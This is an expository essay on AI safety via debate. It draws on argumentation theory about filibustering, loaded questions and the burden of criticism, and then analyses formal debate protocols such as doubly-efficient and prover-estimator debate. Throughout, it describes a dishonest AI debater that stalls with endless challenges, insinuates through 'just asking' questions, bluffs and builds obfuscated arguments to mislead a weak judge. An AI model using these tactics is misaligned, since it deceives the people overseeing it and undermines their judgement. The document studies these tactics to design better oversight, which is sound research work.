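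The relevance rule matters if Alice changes her argument. Suppose that after move 8 she withdraws the point about line 4 and reports a test run in which the program crashed. Bob must then respond to the test run. He can't keep attacking her first argument, because defeating it would no longer affect her claim.

Move 8 is a fair question if Bob hasn't seen the code. But if Alice answers it by quoting line 4, he can ask why he should accept the quotation, and then why he should accept whatever she says to support it. Each challenge targets a new statement that he hasn't conceded, and Alice's claim is out until she answers. Prakken calls this filibustering, and the rules allow it.

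It also makes the game's running score a poor substitute for a judge's verdict. If the debate has a fixed length and Bob speaks last, he can win by ending with "Why?" Prakken proves that the score matches the logic of the arguments under certain conditions, chiefly that the players have made every counterargument that the record supports. But only premises with no unanswered challenge count in the proof, so Bob's last question removes a premise even if that premise is true.

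Prakken treats "do not challenge too much" as a convention for cooperative people rather than a rule of the game. He warns that self-interested software "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing", so designers may have to write such conventions into the rules. His description also fits an AI debater trained only to win.

### Ways to end the chain

In his review, Prakken suggests two remedies for filibustering. The first is a context, a set of facts fixed in advance that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case. If the context included the program's code, Bob could not persist with move 8. This amounts to foundationalism by agreement, since the designers choose which claims stand by default. A context helps only where the designers can settle some facts before the debate begins.

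The second remedy is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof after a challenge. The judge could tell Bob to argue that line 4 does not divide by the length. This would stop a bluff, but it could also defeat an honest debater. When Alice suspects a flaw in a twelve-step proof but can't find it, she can't argue that any particular step is false. If the judge reverses the burden at each step she questions, she loses to an obfuscated argument. Capping the number of challenges is an even cruder remedy.

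Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool designed games in which a player's beliefs limit when it can ask questions. In one game, a player who hears a claim must accept it if its own standards for acceptance allow, and otherwise must assert the opposite if it can. It may ask "Why?" only if it can do neither. The players draw their arguments from what they already believe and what the other has said, so dialogues tend to be short. But a judge would have to know a debater's beliefs and standards to tell whether it had broken the rule.

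Strict rules can also block honest moves. In Prakken's example, a witness under cross-examination says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, and then whether that day fell in the summer holiday. She says yes to both, and he asks whether all students are away in the summer. His first two questions don't challenge anything she has said, so Prakken's game doesn't allow them, even though they set up the contradiction. The games of Mackenzie and of Walton and Krabbe allow such questions, but they also allow irrelevant ones.

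In another of Prakken's examples, the rules keep a speaker from using a good reply. She gave one reason for a premise, then switched to another when challenged. Her opponent now argues from the assumption that the first reason is false. Her best reply assumes this too, but she never formally withdrew that reason, so the reply would contradict a claim she is still committed to. The relevance rule prevents her from withdrawing it now, because it no longer affects the main claim. A debater who corrects a mistake could therefore lose despite being right.

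### A language model as the sceptic

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system in which a language model is designed to question a human expert persistently, to turn the expert's knowledge into a formal record of which statements follow from which. The expert states commitments and denials. The model asks about gaps in them and points out tensions, which are sets of statements it flags as incompatible. The expert can retract a statement, refine it or contest the tension. The system records an inference only if the expert accepts the tension behind it.

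The model's 786 lines of instructions tell it to be "relentless but patient", to interpret the expert charitably, and to keep each challenge open until the expert has really resolved it. They also tell it to state the challenge clearly and then wait, without badgering. It can wait because every commitment, challenge and tension has its own entry in a shared online list, so an unanswered question stays there even if the model doesn't repeat it.

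Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of documents that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges, such as whether an activity can take no time. By the end there were 19 commitments, nine recorded inferences and no open tensions. The expert had also retracted an earlier statement from the exchange that a single relation in the standard was enough to identify the same thing across different contexts.

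Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that Moreau and colleagues had earlier reconstructed from the standard's records, which included 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. The model's challenges therefore seem to have been about things that mattered. But those published problems may have been in its training data, and the expert already knew the subject well. Allen says the trial did not test whether the system can reveal tensions an expert has overlooked. The trial was a single session and did not compare the system with any other method.

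Persistent questioning does little harm in Elenchus because the model gains nothing from leaving a challenge unresolved and the expert has the final say. If the model points out a tension that doesn't exist, the expert contests it and loses only one turn. Neither protection applies in AI debate. Bob benefits when Alice's claim remains in doubt, and if debaters could dismiss challenges by contesting them, he could dismiss all of hers.

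A shared list of open questions could carry over, though. Judges in OpenAI's 2019 debates lost track of which questions the dishonest debater had ignored, and a list would have kept those questions visible. Alice also wouldn't have to use up words repeating a question. The judge would have to decide when a question had been answered, and a weak judge might decide wrongly. The list would make a repeated challenge like move 7 easy to spot, but Bob could still fill it with new challenges like move 8.

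## What the questioner owes when "just asking"

Bob can keep issuing new challenges because none of them adds to his own commitments. If Alice complains, he can say that he is only asking. An article from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, sums up the defence he might give: statements can be wrong because they make claims about the world, but questions only request information, so asking one is never wrong. The article rejects this defence because questions contain assumptions, which the asker indirectly affirms.

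### What a question takes for granted

An assumption of this kind is called a presupposition. According to a story that is probably untrue, Charles II asked the Royal Society why a full bowl of water overflows when a dead fish is put in, but not when a live one is. The members started looking for an explanation, although a live fish makes the bowl overflow too. The king's question took a falsehood for granted without asserting it.

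Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, defines a presupposition as something the asker presumes the respondent will accept, and that the respondent becomes committed to by giving any direct answer. Anyone who answers "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" with a date admits to having cheated. A question is loaded if it has a presupposition that the respondent is not committed to. It is complex if its presupposition has several parts, joined by words such as "and", "or" or "if". The tax question is both, but many complex questions are harmless, such as "Is Linda wearing a red hat today or a green hat?"

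Listeners often accept a presupposition without thinking about it. If a colleague says that she has to collect her son from school, people who didn't know she had a son believe it. This saves time, but it lets a debater slip in a disputed claim. Alice can use some of her words to reject the claim, but by then the judge may have absorbed it.

Ordinary speakers hold people responsible for what their questions presuppose. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found that people call a question a lie if the speaker intends to convey a presupposition that he or she believes is false, even when they could call it misleading or deceptive instead. A debate judge would find this standard hard to apply, because it depends on what the debater believes.

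### Insinuation

A speaker who insinuates a claim can later deny having made it. Robinson and colleagues give an example from a White House press briefing in September 2024. Rumours were spreading that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said political leaders should not attack vulnerable communities. James Rosen, a Newsmax reporter, asked, "Are there any invulnerable communities?" When she refused to answer, he said he was just asking a question.

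Robinson and colleagues argue that Jean-Pierre clearly meant that these immigrants were especially vulnerable, and that Rosen's question covertly replaced this assumption with a weaker one. They distinguish this tactic from sealioning, which usually relies on repetition, but someone can do both by repeating the same insinuating question. Their reading of the briefing depends on Rosen's intent, which people will disagree about.

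Robinson and colleagues also describe a boss who asks whether anyone is available to take the opening shift tomorrow. Someone asks whether that is an order. If the boss says yes, the question was an indirect order. If the boss retreats to "I was just asking", they conclude that the question was never sincere. Alice can respond to Bob in the same way by asking, "Are you claiming that someone altered the data?" If he says yes, he takes on a burden of proof, and if he says no, the judge has his denial on record.

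Roberts, in *Just-asking questions*, explains how a question can create doubt even though the asker commits to nothing. In this account, a question only raises an issue for discussion, and listeners interpret it based on who they think knows the answer. If the speaker seems to know less than the listener, the question sounds like a sincere request. If the speaker clearly knows the answer, it sounds like an exam question. If neither is likely to know, it presents the issue as an open controversy.

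Roberts applies this to newspaper headlines. Readers expect a newspaper to know as much about a story as anyone, and to state the answer if it has one. A headline phrased as a question therefore suggests that nobody knows the answer. The technology journalist Ian Betteridge joked that the answer to any such headline is "no", because journalists write these headlines when they lack the facts to support the story.

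A weak judge may reason about the debaters in much the same way. If Bob asks whether we are sure the data weren't altered, the judge may infer that the matter is open, even if Bob knows it is settled. Roberts's account is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often people draw this inference.

Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that indirect speech protects speakers considerably but not completely. Others can hold them to an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. When Bob first asks Alice, "Are we sure the data weren't altered?", he could be asking about routine checks, so by this standard he isn't accusing anyone. If Alice describes the checks and he asks again in the same words, the innocent interpretation becomes harder to believe.

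### Checking a loaded question against the record

The textbook example of a loaded question is "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" Krabbe describes a profile of dialogue that Walton drew to show when the question is fair. The questioner first asks whether the respondent has a spouse, then whether the respondent has ever beaten the spouse, and perhaps whether this happened regularly. If the respondent answers yes each time, the questioner may ask about stopping. The question is abusive if the questioner skips the earlier ones, because the respondent never had a chance to say no.

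A judge with a record of the debaters' commitments could check a question in three steps:

1. List everything that a direct answer would commit the respondent to.
2. Look for each item among the respondent's existing commitments.
3. If every item is there, expect a direct answer. If one is missing, let the respondent reject the question. The questioner then has to ask about the missing item, or assert it and defend it.

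Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a fertiliser increases wheat yields, and Alice relies on a field trial. Bob asks, "Why did the researchers alter the yield figures after the harvest?" The judge finds no record of any alteration, so Bob has skipped a step. He should first ask whether anyone changed the trial's data file after the harvest, and then whether the changes affected the yield figures. If Alice says yes to both, his original question is a good one.

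The judge has to compare meanings as well as words. Alice might concede that the researchers "altered the file," meaning that they corrected the spelling of a farm's name. If Bob then asks why they altered the data, he appears to rely on her concession but suggests something much worse.

Walton thinks a loaded question is fallacious only when it is used to prevent the respondent from rejecting the allegation. In ordinary conversation, people can usually say that they don't accept what a question assumes. The ancient Greek philosopher Alexinus once asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The man replied, "I was not beating him and have not stopped," but Alexinus insisted on a plain yes or no.

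Restricting the answers to a question can do serious harm. Walton describes a police investigator who asked a young man with an intellectual disability where he had hidden a murder weapon, "in the field or the chimney?" The man said the chimney, but the police found nothing there. He turned out not to have been near the scene at the time, and a prisoner confessed that he and a friend had committed the murder. The young man had chosen one of the two answers to please the investigator.

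Cross-examination in AI debate would have the same fault if it limited the answers too much. Suppose Bob asks a copy of Alice whether the researchers altered the data before or after the harvest, and the copy may give only one of those answers. Either answer would let Bob show the judge an apparent admission that the researchers altered the data, so the copy needs to be able to reject the question.

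Checking for presuppositions does not catch every insinuation. Alice can answer yes or no to "Are we sure the data weren't altered?" without conceding that anyone altered them, so the question isn't loaded. But it can still make the judge suspicious of the trial. Walton's profile doesn't require Bob to explain why he asked.

### The burden of criticism

In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) ask what someone who raises a doubt owes the other party. In their main example, Bruce tells Wilma there is no living organism in a test tube. She asks why not, and he says the tube contains no phosphorus. When she asks whether he is sure, he replies, "Why do you doubt our investigations?"

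Van Laar and Krabbe think Bruce's question is usually a good move, even though he may seem to be dodging his burden of proof. He still has to defend his claim about phosphorus, but if Wilma explains her doubt, he may learn what they need to settle first. Her burden of criticism requires her to respond adequately when he questions her criticism, but not to criticise him in the first place.

Van Laar and Krabbe compare several ways Wilma can express her doubt. In a pure challenge, she only asks for reasons, and Bruce has to guess what kind would satisfy her. In a bound challenge, she adds a consideration that might count against his claim: "Are you sure there's no living organism? What about the possibility that arsenic is doing the work of phosphorus?" Bruce then knows he has to rule out arsenic or show that it wouldn't matter.

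She can also deny Bruce's claim. In a weak denial, she says that he hasn't ruled out life in the tube and isn't likely to. In a strong denial, she says that there is life in it, and so takes on a burden of proof herself. Bruce learns no more about how to convince her from either denial than from a pure challenge. He learns more if she adds a reason, for example that she put in microbes that can live on arsenic.

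In an argued challenge, a speaker questions something that people in the conversation normally take for granted and gives an argument for doing so. For example, biologists assume that life requires six elements, including phosphorus. If Wilma tells Bruce that recent findings give biologists reason to doubt this assumption, he knows which findings he has to answer.

Wilma can offer a consideration without claiming that it is true. Van Laar and Krabbe borrow the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's idea of a cautious assertion, in which a speaker claims only that something is the case for all the other party has shown. Wilma can therefore mention arsenic without proving that there is any in the tube. If she states outright that there is, she has to defend that statement.

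This lets an honest doubter be specific, but it also leaves room for insinuation. Bob could ask, "What about the possibility that the researchers invented the figures?" That would be a bound challenge, and he wouldn't have to prove that they did. Alice would at least know what to answer, and could point to the handwritten records from each plot.

### Doubting what both sides took for granted

What Wilma owes depends on the status of the claim she questions. Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish four possibilities:

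- She has never accepted the claim, or has clearly withdrawn her acceptance.
- She has made a free concession, for example by letting the claim pass without criticism. She can take it back later.
- The claim is a presumption. She can stop accepting it, but she has to account for this if asked.
- She has made a fixed concession, which the parties agreed nobody may withdraw during the discussion.

A claim can become a presumption because the parties agree on it at the start, because they have taken up an activity that depends on it, or because it follows from other presumptions by an accepted argument. For example, we can presume that a vicar who climbs into the pulpit accepts that God exists.

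Bruce can respond to a challenge with three different requests:

| Bruce's request | If Wilma has challenged a claim she never accepted or freely conceded | If she has challenged a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: "What makes you doubt it?" | He may ask, but she may decline | He may ask, and she must answer |
| Counterargument: "Why would it be false?" | He may ask only if she has denied the claim, and then she must answer | He may ask only if she has denied the claim, and then she must answer |
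| Validation: "What makes it legitimate to challenge this?" | He may not ask | He may ask, and she must answer |

The duty is stronger for presumptions, since Bruce may have joined the discussion only because he thought he and Wilma agreed on them. If Wilma withdraws one, he has to decide whether to continue and how to argue. If she then won't explain why she withdrew it, she commits what van Laar and Krabbe call the Fallacy of Thwarting, because she has taken away a shared starting point without telling him her new position.

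A questioner who refuses a request for validation evades a burden of proof, because the speaker asked her to argue that her challenge was legitimate. Rescorla is less demanding. He thinks someone who doubts that the speaker has a physical body owes an explanation but not a proof. Van Laar and Krabbe agree that the doubter needn't prove the opposite, but they also want an argument for why the doubt is appropriate.

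If Wilma merely asks a question, Bruce can't respond by telling her to prove him wrong, even when his claim is a presumption. Likewise, Peter couldn't demand that Olga prove the weather would turn.

Van Laar and Krabbe think the discussion goes better if Wilma explains her doubt, even when she is allowed not to. They call this a responsibility, not an obligation. *Criticism in Need of Clarification* (van Laar, 2014) looks for dialogue rules that would encourage people to accept this responsibility and be specific enough about their doubts. For example, someone who asks "Why? Says who?" hasn't made clear whether an expert's opinion would convince them, or whether a popular opinion would do.

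In *Commentary on: Jan Albert van Laar's "Criticism in need of clarification"*, Macagno (2013) asks how to distinguish a reasonable request for a critic's grounds from a mischievous one. A speaker may need those grounds to give a useful answer, but may also ask for them to avoid defending a claim. Like van Laar, Macagno considers what the critic has questioned. On this view, giving reasons is optional when the critic doubts a contested claim but required when the critic doubts a presumption.

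Suppose an argument relies on the opinion of an expert called Erwin. The critic can ask whether Erwin knows the subject or is biased, and the arguer has to reply. But if the critic asks why anyone should accept what experts say, the critic has to give reasons, because the participants had taken it for granted that expert opinion counts.

Macagno also points out that vague challenges carry little risk for the critic. Someone who only asks "Why?" probably won't have to justify the question, but the arguer can answer in many ways. A critic who asks whether any expert supports the claim leaves the arguer fewer options, but may have to explain why other evidence wouldn't be enough. This gives a debater who wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to stay vague.

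Presumptions can also be misused. Macagno notes that speakers sometimes take things for granted without good reason, such as a new definition of a word that the listener would reject. He still expects the listener to give reasons for rejecting it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by writing "as both sides accept" before a disputed claim and demanding an explanation from anyone who doubts it. The judge should check that both sides accepted the claim before enforcing the stronger duty to explain doubts.

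### Does a doubter need evidence?

Walton distinguishes ordinary premises and assumptions, which a critic can challenge just by asking about them, from exceptions, which are premises a critic can challenge only with a counterargument. In *Motivated Doubts*, van Laar (2014) prefers the name "normality premises" for exceptions, and argues that a critic can challenge them by giving a consideration that explains the doubt, without having to prove anything.

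People who cite a study usually take it for granted that nobody tampered with the data, so this would seem to be a normality premise. On Walton's view, Bob would need to argue that someone did tamper with the data. On van Laar's, he could say that nine of the plots have suspiciously similar yields and ask Alice to explain this, without having to show that tampering caused the similarity.

Van Laar's standard is better for an honest debater who has noticed something odd but can't prove that it matters. Walton's gives more protection against a dishonest debater, who will find it much easier to think of a suspicious-sounding detail than to prove fraud. Van Laar acknowledges that his standard gives the critic a strategic advantage, but defends it as a way to encourage criticism and to help arguers answer the critic's particular doubt.

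### "Are we sure the data weren't altered?"

In the debate about fertiliser, suppose Bob asks this question in each of three rounds. He could have expressed his doubt in more informative ways:

| Form | Bob's words | What Alice learns | What Bob owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure challenge | "Why should I accept that nobody altered the data?" | He wants evidence of some kind | An explanation on request, if the claim is a presumption |
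| Bound challenge | "Why should I accept that? What about the nine plots with almost identical yields?" | She has to explain the yields or show that they don't matter | On request, if the claim is a presumption, how the yields cast doubt on it |
| Weak denial | "You haven't shown that nobody altered the data, and I doubt that you can." | He expects her to fail, but she doesn't know why | The same as for a pure challenge |
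| Strong denial | "Someone altered the data." | He holds the opposite view, but she doesn't know why | An argument that someone altered them |
| Argued challenge | "We both started from these data, but the farm has since withdrawn them, so we shouldn't rely on them." | She has to answer the news of the withdrawal | A defence of his argument for questioning the shared data |

If asked, a debater who challenges a presumption must argue that the challenge is legitimate, even if he only posed a question. An argued challenge already includes that argument.

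The original wording is closest to a pure challenge, although the word "sure" makes it harder to satisfy. Alice can give good evidence that nobody altered the data, but Bob can always say she isn't completely sure. She should address whether there is good reason to trust the data, and leave certainty aside.

Suppose the designers gave both debaters the data file and told them to treat it as genuine unless they found a reason not to. This makes its authenticity a presumption. In round one, Bob asks his question, which is legitimate. Alice asks what makes him doubt the data and points out that the file matches a copy the farm deposited with a library on the day of the harvest.

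In round two, Bob ignores her request and asks again. He has now challenged a presumption and withheld his grounds, so he has committed the Fallacy of Thwarting. The judge can establish this by checking the designers' instructions, Alice's request and Bob's reply, without knowing what Bob was trying to do.

In round three, he asks again. If he has accepted Alice's argument about the deposited copy, he must now say which part of it he no longer accepts. Van Laar and Krabbe consider it a fallacy to challenge the conclusion of an accepted argument while still accepting its premises and the step from them to the conclusion. If he has merely said nothing about the copy, he has made at most a free concession and can still dispute it. He could fairly give Alice something new to answer by asking, "What if someone altered the figures before the farm deposited the copy?"

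The verdict on round two changes if Alice introduced the trial herself and Bob never accepted that its data were genuine. She may still ask why he doubts them, but he owes her no explanation and commits no fallacy by declining to give one. His criticism is then unhelpful, and the judge may give it little weight. Designers who want to discourage this kind of question would have to state in advance which facts both sides start from, or require reasons for doubting contested claims too.

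### Doubts without stated grounds

The main objection to a duty to explain one's doubts is that an honest doubter may be unable to put her reasons into words. A reviewer can feel that a result is too neat before finding anything wrong with it. Similarly, an honest debater may be unable to locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Requiring her to explain every doubt would keep her from asking questions when she most needed to.

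Van Laar and Krabbe allow for this by saying that an opponent should provide her considerations "if available". Elsewhere they limit her responsibility to considerations she is aware of. But in their rules for presumptions, they simply require an answer and don't explain what happens if she has none. A sensible reading is that she should say so. Alice could then reply, "I have no specific reason, but I would like to see the original records." She has explained her position, so she hasn't thwarted the discussion.

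Bob can also use the exception by saying that he has no particular reason for asking about the data, and the judge can't tell whether this is true. But the judge still learns from the admission that nothing on record supports his suspicion. It would be unfair to treat the admission as evidence that the data are genuine, since an honest debater might have to make the same one about data that someone had altered.

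Bob may prefer to invent a reason. He can offer it tentatively, so he need not defend it, and once Alice has answered it he can offer another. The duty to explain would then replace one vague question with a series of specific ones. Alice could answer each and move on, which she can't do with "Are we sure?", but she might still run out of words.

The philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in his published commentary on the burden of criticism, objects that the duty makes no sense in debates where each side only wants to win. When Wilma explains her doubt, she tells Bruce how to overcome it, which is self-defeating if she wants to beat him. Dascal values cooperative criticism, and cites Leibniz, who looked for what he could learn from other people's work before looking for its faults. But he doesn't think cooperative criticism can be an obligation in every kind of debate.

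AI debaters aim only to win, so they have no reason to explain their doubts voluntarily. The designers could still require them to, since an explanation may help the judge even when it hurts the debater who gives it. This requirement would also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. If Alice explains exactly why she doubts a false claim, Bob can adjust his defence to fit her explanation, as Peter did with Olga.

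## Debate protocols that limit or penalise challenges

The rules in the last few sections rely on a judge to recognise an unfair question, which a weak judge may fail to do. Designers can instead write rules that keep an unfair question from helping the debater who asks it. Nobody then has to decide whether Bob is stalling or has a real doubt.

### Following one objection to the end

One such rule is recursion to a depth limit. In each round, the debaters choose one disputed point as the subject of the next round. They stop at a fixed depth, or when they reach a claim the judge can check, and whoever wins the last dispute wins the debate. OpenAI's team used a version of this rule in 2019 to stop debaters from changing the subject.

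*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the same kind of halving as the prime-counting example to settle disputes about a program's result. Alice states what the program's memory holds halfway through its run, and Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They keep halving the disputed part until a single step remains for the judge to check.

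Bob can't stall, because each of his challenges halves the dispute and he can't return to the half he gave up. If Alice is right about every midpoint, she wins whichever halves he picks. If her result is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob can find that error by running the program himself.

Debates in ordinary language need more rules. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a format that randomly selects which debater picks the next topic. A dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is selected, so the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. They propose that after each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater picks the next topic, and if both will, one is selected at random to pick it. A debater with a real flaw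 to expose can expect to regain the lost score, while one who only repeats a question keeps losing more. The amount has to be small enough that the first debater will still continue and large enough to deter the second.

Pursuing a single point also makes it harder to challenge an argument whose statements are all true but together suggest something false. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let a debater choose to pursue the question of which answer is better, given everything said in that round.

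A debate decided by one final claim can also reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more than the honest one when the claim is true, and ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, less when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher.

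### One challenge, settled by sampling

The halving game assumes that every step has a definite answer, but many steps in a real argument depend on human judgement, which varies from person to person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore designed a second protocol in which the answer to a step is a probability, such as the share of people who would say "yes". They call their protocols doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater need only a reasonable amount of computation.

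In their example, a researcher asks for a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes a study and claims that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

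In general, Alice claims that a plan will end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this. The debate then goes as follows:

1. For each step, Alice states p, the probability that it comes out "yes" given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. The debaters draw the step's result using that probability. Each asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the result is "yes" if what remains is at most p. Neither debater can rig the draw alone, because the total is random if either number is.
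3. Bob may stop the debate, and should do so if p is wrong.
4. If he stops it, the judge samples that step r times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from p by at least 1/(4d), and Alice wins if it doesn't.
5. If he never stops it, Alice wins if the last step comes out "yes".

The numbers d and r depend on K, which measures how much small errors can add up. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" is off by less than Kε. An average of many answers has a K of about 1, because a small error in each answer changes the average only slightly. Asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even gives a very high K, because changing one answer reverses the result.

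| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 150K, rounded up | 150 |
| Gap from his own estimate at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Judge's tolerance | 1/(4d) | 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points |
| Judge's samples, r | 192d² log 100 | 19.9 million |

The formula for r doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the proof implies that it is e. An honest debater in a plan of T steps takes R = 192d² log(100T) samples of each step. The proof then gives the chance of a large sampling error, 2e^(−R/(192d²)), as 1/(50T), which is correct only if the logarithm is natural. Base 10 would have given 8.6 million samples and base 2 would have given 28.7 million.

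To settle one objection about one study when K = 1, the judge would need 19.9 million human answers, which would take about 166 years of full-time work at a minute each. The number counts as constant in the theory because it doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but it grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would require two billion answers. The proof uses a loose estimate of sampling error. With the usual normal approximation, two million answers would be enough for K = 1, which is still far too many.

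Designers could accept a wider tolerance, say 10 percentage points, and ask roughly 540 people. But d would then be 2.5, and by the same reasoning, errors too small for the judge to catch could shift the final probability by 40 points. The protocol requires far fewer judgments if every step has a definite answer, as when a line of code either runs or doesn't, because the judge then needs to check the disputed step only once.

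### Why bluffing doesn't pay

Suppose Alice is honest and K = 1. She has sampled each step herself, and the probability she states is almost always within 1/1200 of the true probability. The judge's result is also within 1/1200 of the true probability at least 49 times in 50. When both are this close, they differ by less than 1/600 and Alice wins. So Bob has at most a 2% chance of winning if he stops the debate at an accurate step.

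Alice's opponent usually does better by staying silent than by bluffing, because even when her claim is true, the last step may come out "no" up to a third of the time. But if he can see from the earlier steps that he is about to lose, a bluff raises his chance of winning from zero to at most 2%. The proof shows that even with such bluffs, the honest debater wins at least 60% of debates, whichever side it is on. The majority verdict from 101 runs of the debate would be right about 98% of the time.

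A computer-checked version of the proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, confirms that the protocol is correct. It uses slightly different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting over their own in case of doubt.

Bob can't wear Alice down, because his first challenge ends the debate. He also doesn't have to explain the challenge, so an honest Bob who finds a step suspicious but can't say why can just point to it, and the sample shows whether he was right.

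The drawback is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that people could check, even though the judge looks at only one of them. For a large piece of software, she would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Bob also has to be able to find the faulty step.

### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

Obfuscated arguments are designed so that he can't. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knows these primes, but quick tests show that the number isn't prime. The honest debater uses such a test and gives a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues:

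1. RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X.
2. It has none above X either.
3. So it has none at all.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ones, the honest debater can only keep guessing.

A rule that challengers must name the flaw therefore defeats an honest debater who can't find it. If one step in a thousand is false, he will guess the right one in only one debate in a thousand. But if the judge accepts "there must be an error somewhere", a dishonest debater can say this about any sound argument, including the proof in the RSA example that the test works. A judge who checks a few steps learns little, because almost every step of a flawed argument is also true.

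Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor means little. They were more worried by their debates about physics puzzles, because for every puzzle they studied, they could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. To build one, you take the answer you have to defend and find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. You argue that this claim is true and implies your answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, you are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and you don't need to know which assumptions are false.

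Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long and fragile. Two had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Where the debaters disagreed, the largest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

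### Expressing doubt as a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol built around robust arguments. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge checks the last subclaim.

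Leaving aside a factor that raises the stakes in later rounds, Alice's score for a round is

s × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The sign s is +1 if she says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and she says this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such claims are true 90% of the time, her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. She can profit only if she knows something that Bob's estimate leaves out.

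Only the last round uses a human judgement. In earlier rounds, the probabilities Bob gives to the parts of the claim determine the outcome, so Alice scores when those probabilities contradict each other.

Now suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, so she earns almost nothing from the argument. This time the rules let Bob win by saying, in effect, that there is an error somewhere.

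A dishonest Bob could abuse this when Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of which have to be true. He can say that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. He is then wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.01, so Alice can expose only a small error at any one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100. If the claim is instead that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, then a quarter of those favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4.

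Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, so the researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and debating the rest.

The protocol also guarantees only that Bob does well on average over many questions, whereas the doubly-efficient protocol gives the honest debater the advantage on every question. Bob's strategy has to respond to Alice's (a Stackelberg equilibrium), so developers would have to update him several times for each update to Alice. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is over a billion.

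The stability condition was hard to define. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities where it should have used the separate probability of each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and joined the paper as authors, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

### Choosing what to challenge by lottery

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities the protocol prescribes, and they continue with that one. After d rounds, the judge checks the subclaim they have reached.

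Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support her view. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false entry, even if he has no idea which entries are false. But if she lists only 50 papers, a single false entry is enough to overturn the majority, so his chance might be only one in 50. He may reject this kind of argument as too sensitive.

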